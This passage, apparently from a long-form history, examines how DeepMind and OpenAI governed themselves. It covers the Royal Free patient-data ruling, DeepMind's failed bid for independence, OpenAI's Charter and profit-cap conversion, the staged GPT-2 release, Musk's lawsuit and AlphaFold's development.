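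DeepMind also took part in more public efforts. In 2016 it helped found the Partnership on AI, an industry body, with Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. Suleyman, one of its two interim chairs, said the partnership would complement the ethics board, not replace it. In October 2017 the company launched DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit to study questions such as fairness, privacy and the economic effects of AI, with Bostrom among its outside fellows. Both bodies could study problems and recommend solutions, but neither could stop a DeepMind project or make the company adopt a recommendation.

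### Streams and the Royal Free hospital

DeepMind's work with the National Health Service (NHS) tested its promises on a much smaller matter than AGI. Clinicians at the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs hospitals in London, approached the company, and the two began working together in July 2015. They produced Streams, a phone app to help staff detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. A blood test can reveal the condition early, but only if someone looks at the result in time. Streams compared a patient's new result with earlier ones and alerted a doctor or nurse if the change was dangerous. It used an existing NHS formula and no machine learning.

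The hospital handed over patient data to test the app, under an agreement it signed on 30 September 2015 with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the agreement covered about 1.6 million partial patient records, which identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years.

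British hospitals can usually share records without asking a patient if the purpose is that patient's own care. In 2015, the Royal Free gave patient records to DeepMind to check that a kidney app worked safely. These would have included, for example, the record of a woman who went there with a broken wrist in 2012. She might have agreed if asked, but she had no reason to expect it.

In June 2016 the campaign group medConfidential complained to the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient information, and to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The Guardian said in February 2017 that the Royal Free had shared the data on an "inappropriate legal basis", according to medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017). In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the hospital had failed to comply with the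 Data Protection Act. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) lists several shortcomings, including that the hospital had not adequately told patients it would use their data in the test. The law firm HSF Kramer counted four or more data protection principles involved in *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017).

The ICO asked the Royal Free to

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and for any future trials;
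- explain how it would respect patients' confidentiality in future trials;
- assess the effects on privacy, with specific steps towards transparency; and
- commission an audit of the trial, which the Commissioner could publish.

The hospital made these commitments in a signed undertaking. The ICO could have fined it up to £500,000 or issued a binding enforcement notice, but did neither, and the hospital could keep using Streams. The ruling put no obligations on DeepMind, because the law at the time placed the legal duties on the organisation that decided how to use the data. The ICO regarded the hospital as that organisation and DeepMind as a contractor following its instructions. This was a reasonable reading of the contract, but it meant the regulator could not use its main legal powers against the company whose involvement had caused the public concern.

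Patients had little success in court either. Andrew Prismall sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people for misuse of private information. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2024. Because the claim covered so many people, it had to rely on what they all had in common, and the judges did not think this gave every one of them a case.

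The project did have benefits. Nurses at the Royal Free said Streams saved them two hours a day, according to *Google's DeepMind Health told to explain how it will make money* (2018), an article by the news service Science|Business. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, acknowledged the "huge potential" of such work. The hospital could have pursued the same benefits while telling patients what it was doing.

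### The panel of independent reviewers

In February 2016, Suleyman launched a health division called DeepMind Health and announced a panel of nine outside reviewers. The announcement came four months before medConfidential's complaint, although Science|Business describes the panel as an attempt to defuse the controversy over patient records. The panel's first annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017) lists among its members Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Mike Bracken, who had led the British government's digital service. The chair was Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament.

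This panel was more open than the secret ethics board in almost every respect. Its members worked without pay, met four times a year and published their findings annually. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society praised DeepMind for giving the panel full access and its own budget without asking members to sign non-disclosure agreements. Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that DeepMind had looked for people "who could be angry and critical". In the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's 2018 report, Huppert called the arrangement "very unusual and brave" for a commercial company and said he knew of only one similar example.

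The panel was weak because it could not make DeepMind do anything, or block a contract or a transfer of data. DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017) describes the reviewers as free to ask any question, explore any area and reach their own conclusions. Bracken resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than real oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. He had asked Suleyman to give the reviewers the powers of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board and vote on its decisions, and Suleyman had scoffed at the idea. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of this.

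Huppert replied that the panel was a "more radical" form of governance than Bracken expected, because its members could speak openly while directors have to keep company business confidential. He was right that public criticism has power over a company, especially one that needs hospitals to trust it. But it works only while the company cares about the criticism and keeps the critics in place.

In 2018 the panel examined DeepMind Health's business model and its relationship with Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015. It also proposed 12 ethical principles for companies working in health. On 8 November 2018, news broke that Google was creating its own health division, and five days later DeepMind announced that its health team would join it. Hodson learned through freedom of information requests that the hospitals had only three days' notice. DeepMind then disbanded the panel, saying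 that reviewers chosen for a British business would probably not suit a global one.

Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and critics saw the transfer of Streams to Google as a broken promise. DeepMind answered that the transfer alone did not allow Google to use the data in its other products. It also said that no contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospital's consent. The first point is hard to accept in full, because Streams itself was about to become a Google product. The second was a real legal limit, because each hospital could refuse to transfer its contract. The reviewers could not stop their own panel from being shut down.

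Huppert later reflected on the experience in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* and argued for stronger laws, although he thought laws alone would be too blunt. He also asked how sure anyone can be that a company whose present leaders are benevolent will stay that way. DeepMind Health could change course even if its leaders did not change their minds, because the decision was no longer theirs alone.

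### Project Mario

By then, DeepMind's leaders had been trying for several years to protect the whole company from such a decision. The creation of Alphabet had given them an opening by separating Google's main business from the group's other ventures. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis, calls their campaign Project Mario. Mallaby told Axios in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) that they used lawyers and bankers to press the case.

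One proposal was a board made up of people from DeepMind, people from Alphabet and outsiders. If no group had a majority, the outsiders' votes would decide disputes between DeepMind and Alphabet, such as whether a powerful system was safe to release. But the plan would work only if Alphabet gave up its normal right as owner to dismiss the board, because otherwise it could replace members who voted against it.

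Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) that DeepMind's founders had also proposed a legal structure that non-profit groups use, because they believed no single company should control such powerful AI. In Britain, many non-profits are companies limited by guarantee, which have no shareholders. Their members promise to pay a small sum if the company fails, and they usually cannot take its profits. If DeepMind had taken this form, Alphabet could no longer have controlled it through shares and would have needed a contract to use its technology.

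The founders discussed their plans with Sundar Pichai, then Google's chief executive, in 2017. Google had strong reasons to refuse. It had bought the whole company, giving Peter Thiel and other early investors a 5,000% return, and had then paid for years of research that brought in little money. In 2017 DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million but spent £200 million on staff alone, and it lost £282 million overall, according to Hodson. By 2019 the annual loss had grown to £477 million. Google told DeepMind that independence made no sense after it had spent so much, according to James Vincent's article for The Verge, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). Google's executives also said repeatedly that the company's future lay in AI, and the plans would have let others decide whether Google could use the technology it was paying for.

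The founders' proposal also had a democratic weakness. A board of respected outsiders would have spread control beyond one company, but only to a few more people, whom the public would not have chosen. Alphabet could at least point out that its directors answered to shareholders.

Still, Alphabet's funding does not settle the founders' main point, because paying for research is a good reason to receive the profits but a weaker one for having sole control over a system that could harm people who aren't shareholders. Alphabet could have kept the commercial rights while an independent board held a veto over releasing systems above some level of danger. This would have resembled the 2014 agreement, but with a clearer trigger and members whom Alphabet could not remove. The veto would also have cost Google money if the most dangerous systems turned out to be the most valuable ones.

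DeepMind had some bargaining power, but little of it was legal. Many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, Hodson reported, and Google did not want to lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's scientific successes also gave Google good publicity when it badly needed some. Larry Page, one of Google's founders and the head of Alphabet, was sympathetic. But he stepped down in December 2019, and Pichai, who had heard the proposal in 2017, took over Alphabet as well. An independent DeepMind would also have needed either Alphabet's money or another source as large. Mallaby argues that the sale gave DeepMind a parent with a steady supply of cash, which OpenAI and Anthropic still lacked in 2026.

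### The end of the talks

In April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that its effort to win a more autonomous structure was over. A board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Verge identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. Suleyman, who had moved from DeepMind to Google, already sat on it, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021).

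This council could probably influence more decisions than the earlier ethics board, because its members ran the company and could stop a project themselves. But it did not bind Google to anything. If the executives approved a dangerous project, no outsider on the council could overrule them, and the executives could change the council's rules. Google had already tried adding outsiders to its own AI oversight. In 2019 it announced a council of eight members that would meet four times that year, then cancelled it after little more than a week amid controversy over some of the people it had chosen (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*).

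DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and was proud to have "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". Operational autonomy let DeepMind run its research day to day but did not give it the right to refuse Alphabet's demands. Neither company explained what had happened to the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. If the agreement was still in force, the public could not tell whether the new council had taken over the Ethics Board's role or the old board still had a claim to any future AGI.

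The dispute continued after 2021. In May 2026, DeepMind staff in Britain who were trying to unionise asked for an independent ethics oversight body (AFP, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). In August, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Some staff told Fortune that power was moving to Google's headquarters in California (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). Google denied this and said the laboratory would keep its own leadership and its freedom to choose its research.

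## OpenAI's 2015 promise of open research, and what became of it

Elon Musk was an early investor in DeepMind, but after Google bought it he wanted a counterweight. Fortune (2023) reported that he traced OpenAI's origin to discussions with Google's co-founder Larry Page. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "someone other than Google" should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their emails, which became public years later through a lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

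The two laboratories competed for the same few researchers. Musk and Demis Hassabis each tried to recruit Ilya Sutskever, a neural network specialist at Google, who wavered before choosing OpenAI. On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind planned "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of having a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The accusation was unfair to DeepMind's founders, who were themselves trying to limit Google's power over AGI.

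### What the announcement promised

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with no need to make money for shareholders. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and hoped to become an institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

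The promise was weaker than many people later remembered. OpenAI encouraged publication but did not require it, and it did not commit to releasing trained models. Three days before the launch, Musk had drafted a version in which spreading AI technology as widely as possible was the company's "underlying philosophy". The final text instead stated a belief about how AI should be distributed, without saying that OpenAI would distribute it.

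The statement also gave the public no part in governance. In June 2015 Altman had proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would decide what that meant in unclear cases. Musk agreed. Altman also expected a continuing discussion about which work to open-source, so the founders had never decided to publish everything.

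OpenAI's announced budget was partly meant to attract recruits. Musk thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with Google's and Facebook's spending, so he wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't. He eventually gave $38 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026).

### Does wide distribution protect people?

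Musk argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes him as saying that if everyone had AI's powers, no small group could have a superpower. Greg Brockman, another founder, told a fact checker at *Wired* in March 2016 that many agents of about the same ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

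The argument works where defenders can respond as fast as attackers. If a fraudster uses AI to write convincing emails, a bank with similar AI can screen them as they arrive. The argument works badly for an engineered virus, because the attacker only has to succeed once, while the defenders need months to make and distribute a vaccine, however many of them have AI. It also addresses only misuse, not misalignment.

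Hassabis challenged the founders on this within a month, emailing Musk on 2 January 2016 that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the danger. He linked to a blog post, *Should AI Be Open?* Earlier copies of the email hid the sender's name, but the trial record, reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), shows that Hassabis sent it. He had a commercial reason to object, since openness was helping a rival recruit, but his argument could still be right.

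Musk passed the email to his colleagues, and Sutskever largely conceded the point. He considered a "hard takeoff", in which one AI improves so quickly that it soon far surpasses all others, so Brockman's balance between similar agents would never form. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, he argued, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a great deal of hardware build an unsafe one first. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, he wrote, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". In the meantime, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

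Sutskever's reasoning is sound if takeoff is fast, and it resembles what Nick Bostrom published a year later. But he did not say when sharing should stop or name anyone outside OpenAI who would have a say in that decision. He also changed who would benefit and how, because published science lets outsiders build AI themselves, while a share of the "fruits" leaves them dependent on whoever holds the technology. Brockman gave *Wired* a milder form of the same reservation, but a researcher who joined in December 2015 because of the founding statement would not have found it there.

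### The Charter, clause by clause

By 2017 OpenAI needed far more money. While building a program to play the video game Dota 2, its researchers found they had badly underestimated the computing power they would need. OpenAI later said it realised then that AGI would take billions of dollars. The founders agreed to create a for-profit company but disagreed about who would run it. Sutskever wrote to Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", in an email quoted by Futurism. Musk called the criticism "the final straw" and told the others to leave or carry on as a non-profit, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. He left the board in early 2018.

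That April, OpenAI published a Charter that would guide it until AGI existed. It has four parts.

Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence it had over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said its main fiduciary duty, meaning an obligation to put someone else's interests first, was to humanity. Humanity cannot go to court to enforce that duty, as a child can if a trustee steals the child's money, so the duty depended on OpenAI's directors and on the state officials who supervise charities. OpenAI also said it expected to need substantial resources and would work to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and backers.

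Under "long-term safety", OpenAI promised to do the research that would make AGI safe and to persuade other developers to use it. It also pledged that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would be worked out case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The pledge was meant to prevent a race in the late stages of AGI development that left no time for precautions.

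The pledge addresses the right problem, but OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival shared its values, was careful enough and was close enough to AGI. Suppose OpenAI thinks that it has a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and that DeepMind has a 60% chance. DeepMind meets the numerical test, but OpenAI could argue that it is just as close itself and that DeepMind therefore did not get there "before we do".

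"Technical leadership" is in tension with OpenAI's promise to leave the AGI race. OpenAI argued that it could not influence AGI through advocacy alone and had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. This argument has some merit, because a laboratory with no strong models has little to offer a safety agreement. But an organisation that must always stay near the front also helps to create the race.

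The Charter's last part, "cooperative orientation", covers work with other institutions and publication. OpenAI was then publishing most of its research. Clark (2018), then its policy director, told Congress the same month that OpenAI's contributions included algorithms with their code, tools for other researchers and policy work. The Charter made Sutskever's private reservation stated policy by warning that safety and security concerns would reduce publication in future, while sharing of safety, policy and standards research would grow.

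### A cap of 100 times

In March 2019 the non-profit created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds. If a first-round investor's $10 million stake earned $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the non-profit would receive the other $4 billion.

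Few investments return 100 times their cost, so the cap would have no effect unless OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. The founders thought AGI might make it that valuable. Much like the Windfall Clause, the cap was a promise about profits in that case. Investors and employees also signed agreements that put the company's duty to the Charter ahead of their own returns.

In 2023 OpenAI described its cap on investors' returns as a safety measure too, saying that the limit gave investors less reason to push for releasing something catastrophically dangerous. That year The Economist reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate the cap would be about six times as high after ten years.

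### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019, a month before it created the company, OpenAI tried a more cautious way to publish. It announced GPT-2, a language model that was trained on text from about eight million web pages and could continue a prompt with several fluent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse, so it released only the smallest version at first. It published larger versions over the next nine months while it watched for misuse.

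| Release in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the previous version. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million.

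The delay gave outsiders time for these studies, but it did not stop others from building the same technology. In August two young researchers from Brown University released their own full-size copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The absence of visible misuse is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI could watch public forums where amateurs talked about the model, but a government's propaganda office would not have discussed its plans there.

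In 2026 Altman called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them. By the end of the GPT-2 release, anyone could download the whole model. OpenAI offered GPT-3, in 2020, only as a service, and users of its later flagship models have also depended on OpenAI for access. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition as well as safety. In its Charter, OpenAI had anticipated secrecy for reasons of safety and security, but not competition.

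### The Partnership on AI

Laboratories could also collaborate without releasing models. In September 2016, DeepMind and other technology companies launched the Partnership on AI, where companies and their critics could agree on good practice. Apple joined in January 2017, when the Partnership also added six directors from outside the large technology companies to match the number of seats the companies held. One was Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and others came from the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of California, Berkeley. Membership later passed 100 organisations, including universities, charities and news outlets.

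The Partnership could only advise its members, not inspect or punish them, and the members did not pool their models or computing power to build AGI. In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned, saying it had found no sign that the Partnership had changed member companies' attitudes or made them consult civil society systematically.

The Partnership's work was more useful than that criticism suggests. In a 2019 report, it concluded that American courts should not rely on existing risk-scoring software to decide whom to jail before trial. The following year it helped launch a public database of AI incidents. After GPT-2 raised the question of when researchers should hold back results, the Partnership published recommendations in 2021, such as reviewing possible harms early in a project. In 2023 OpenAI, the BBC, TikTok and others endorsed its framework for AI-generated media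 and agreed to publish case studies of how they applied it, which outsiders could check. The same year, the Partnership advised developers of frontier models to start with staged and restricted access before considering open release.

### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI's board used its power over the company once, in November 2023, when the directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The non-profit had the formal power to overrule the company's leader whatever investors thought, but in practice it could not do so against the people who built the models and paid for the computers.

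In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with no cap on investors' returns. Its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

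Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total before the non-profit received anything. (OpenAI never published the real figure.) The two arrangements would then divide the returns like this:

| Total returns | Non-profit's part with the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
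| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The conversion gives the Foundation far more than the profit cap would have if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but far less if AGI produces the enormous wealth that the cap was for. A further agreement slightly reduces that loss by giving the Foundation extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI had argued that caps made sense when one laboratory might dominate AGI, but not when there were many. Competition does make a vast windfall for one company less likely, but that is a weak reason to give up the public's claim on the windfall if it comes.

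The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, allowed the conversion only on certain conditions. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, and a Foundation committee can halt the release of a model. These powers are stronger than any an outsider has held over DeepMind. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the conversion took effect. The states gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not also on the corporation's board.

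In June 2026, OpenAI, then valued at around $852 billion, filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026). The Foundation still controlled the corporation, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO, Following Anthropic's Move Toward Public Markets* (2026).

### Open weights again

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The two models have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and the licence allows anyone to use and change them, even commercially. TechTarget's *Belatedly, OpenAI releases 2 new open weight models* reported that the larger model performed close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, on core reasoning. Altman told Fortune (2025) that the aim was "to get AI into the hands of the most people possible".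 OpenAI did not release the training data, and it continued to sell its best models as a service.

OpenAI has sent mixed signals since. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI joined Google, Nvidia, Meta and dozens of others in signing a letter supporting open-weight AI, though Anthropic did not sign. That same month Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on social media that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism", which he called a "dystopian hellscape" (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). He was not announcing company policy. From July to early November 2026, the models on OpenAI's list of new releases, from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 Terra, were products for ChatGPT or its API, and none were offered as open weights.

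### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, saying that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. His complaint described OpenAI as a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI replied that its mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI and that Musk knew this. As proof, it published Sutskever's 2016 email and Musk's reply, "Yup." The email is good evidence that Musk knew, but much weaker evidence that the public did, because the public had seen only the founding statement.

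The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. Musk wanted the defendants to return up to $150 billion to the non-profit, and the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. They also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped or on OpenAI's defence that Musk himself had acted improperly, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

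### Does the Charter still bind OpenAI?

OpenAI still links to the Charter on its website, but the document seems to have little legal support. The 2019 agreements that put the Charter ahead of investors' returns applied to a company that OpenAI has since replaced. The states' conditions protect the mission and safety decisions, and the attorneys general could act if OpenAI broke them. But those conditions give rival laboratories and the public no right to demand that OpenAI keep its pledge to assist. The Foundation's board could order the company to honour the pledge, though the events of 2023 suggest that would be hard if the staff objected.

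OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission statement, which critics have made much of, matters less than what it has done about its specific commitments. OpenAI changed the statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and finally dropped the word, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, dates the cut to the 2024 filing, which reduced the mission to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The mission sentence in OpenAI's 2018 Charter didn't include "safely" either, and the Charter promised safe AGI only in the next sentence.

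Altman published five new principles in April 2026: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not mention the Charter or its pledge to assist a safer project. He came closest to that pledge when he wrote that he expected OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but did not say whether the new ones replaced the Charter. In its public policy agenda in June, OpenAI (2026) said that the five principles guide its work.

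The pledge should be close to taking effect if AGI is near. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have models of roughly comparable ability and say that safety is central to their work, but OpenAI has not offered to stop competing with either. OpenAI could answer that neither is ahead. In September 2026, Brockman said that AGI had in effect arrived with OpenAI's own model. If he is right, the pledge would be obsolete, because no other project could get there first.

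Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don't expect market debut to be imminent* reported that, on the day OpenAI filed to sell shares, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could coordinate frontier AI development and slow it down where necessary. Such a body could restrain every laboratory, which the Charter never could, but it needs governments and competitors to agree. OpenAI could carry out its 2018 pledge on its own.

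## 2016 to 2024: DeepMind turns from games to science, and AlphaFold tests its promise of broad benefit

DeepMind's founders had promised to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, but in 2016 outsiders still knew the company mainly for games. Its first large contribution to "everything else" was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind gave away almost all of AlphaFold 2 in 2021, but in 2024 it held back much more of AlphaFold 3, which a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using to develop drugs.

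### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Go has too many positions for a computer to search them all, and nobody had written rules that reliably separated good positions from bad ones. AlphaGo learned to judge positions, at first from a database of human games.

Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, did without human games. They improved in a loop:

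1. A neural network looks at the board, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search program explores possible continuations. It spends most of its time on moves that the network favours and on lines that turn out well.
3. The program plays one of the moves that the search explored most, then does the same for the other side until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the results of the games.

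Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a 10% probability, but the search looks ahead, rates the resulting positions highly and spends 40% of its time on that move. Training then pushes the network's probability from 10% towards 40%. The next search starts from a better estimate, so it finds still better moves for the network to learn from.

AlphaZero used one design for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, in a match while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). *Learning to Play* describes it as the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong. AlphaGo Zero had made use of the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations. AlphaZero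 did not, because this isn't true of chess, but it was still slightly stronger at Go.

This progression encouraged the founders' belief in general methods. Each version needed less human knowledge of the game and worked at least as well, which is the kind of progress to look for under Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as success across many environments. But self-play needs exact rules, a clear winner and millions of easily simulated practice games, and few problems outside games have all three.

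DeepMind published AlphaZero's method but not its code or trained network. Volunteers rebuilt the chess version as Leela Chess Zero, using computing time they donated. Biologists later rebuilt AlphaFold 3 in much the same way.

### The protein structure problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do, such as carrying oxygen or binding to a virus. Reading the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is relatively easy, but finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that structures were known for about 100,000 proteins and sequences for billions. Researchers had been trying to predict the shape from the sequence for more than 50 years.

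Protein structure prediction suited DeepMind because the results could be scored. Every two years, a contest called CASP gives competitors the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out but not yet published, then compares the competitors' predictions with those structures. CASP co-founder John Moult later said that DeepMind had chosen a problem where it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded.

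### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from known structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, rather than by self-play as AlphaZero had. Its designers also built knowledge of geometry and evolution into the network. It is therefore weaker evidence for general methods than AlphaZero, though much more useful to biologists.

AlphaFold first searches public databases for similar proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. Amino acids at positions that change together across species probably touch in the folded protein. For example, if two touching amino acids have opposite charges, a mutation that reverses one charge may survive only when another mutation reverses the other. Accuracy falls sharply when the program finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and improves little beyond 100.

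The network also keeps a table that records how each pair of amino acids relates in space. It updates the table by considering amino acids in threes, because the distances between them limit one another. If A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. The network passes information back and forth between the table and the related sequences through 48 layers, so a clue in one can correct a guess in the other.

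**Building and refining the shape.** A second part of the network treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network repeatedly moves and turns them until they form a protein. The program then feeds the results back into the whole network and reruns it several times. Jumper and colleagues extracted the intermediate shapes and found that easy proteins settled within the first few layers. For one difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the structure many times and needed nearly all its layers.

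AlphaFold also predicts how accurately it has placed each amino acid, on a scale from 0 to 100. These scores track the real accuracy fairly well (the correlation was 0.76 across 10,795 protein chains), so a biologist can see which parts of a prediction to trust.

One step in the training loosely resembled self-play. The researchers had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 proteins, kept the confident predictions and trained a new network on these along with the real structures. The main training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips. This was modest compared with the computing used to train a leading language model, so a well-funded academic group could feasibly rebuild the system.

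### The result at CASP14

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 contest, CASP14. To score a prediction, Jumper and colleagues laid it over the real structure, left out the worst 5% of amino acids and measured the typical distance between the predicted and true positions along the protein's backbone. AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

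The program did nearly as well outside the contest. On 3,144 newer protein chains with no close match in its training data, its median error was 1.46 ångströms. The program was much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins.

Moult said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem of structure prediction. He meant CASP's task of finding one likely shape for a protein. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those changes.

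### Free code and 200 million structures

In July 2021 DeepMind published the full method, the code for running AlphaFold 2 and the trained parameters. It did not release the training code, which an academic and industrial group called OpenFold later rebuilt. The licence for the parameters at first prohibited commercial use, but DeepMind removed that restriction in January 2022.

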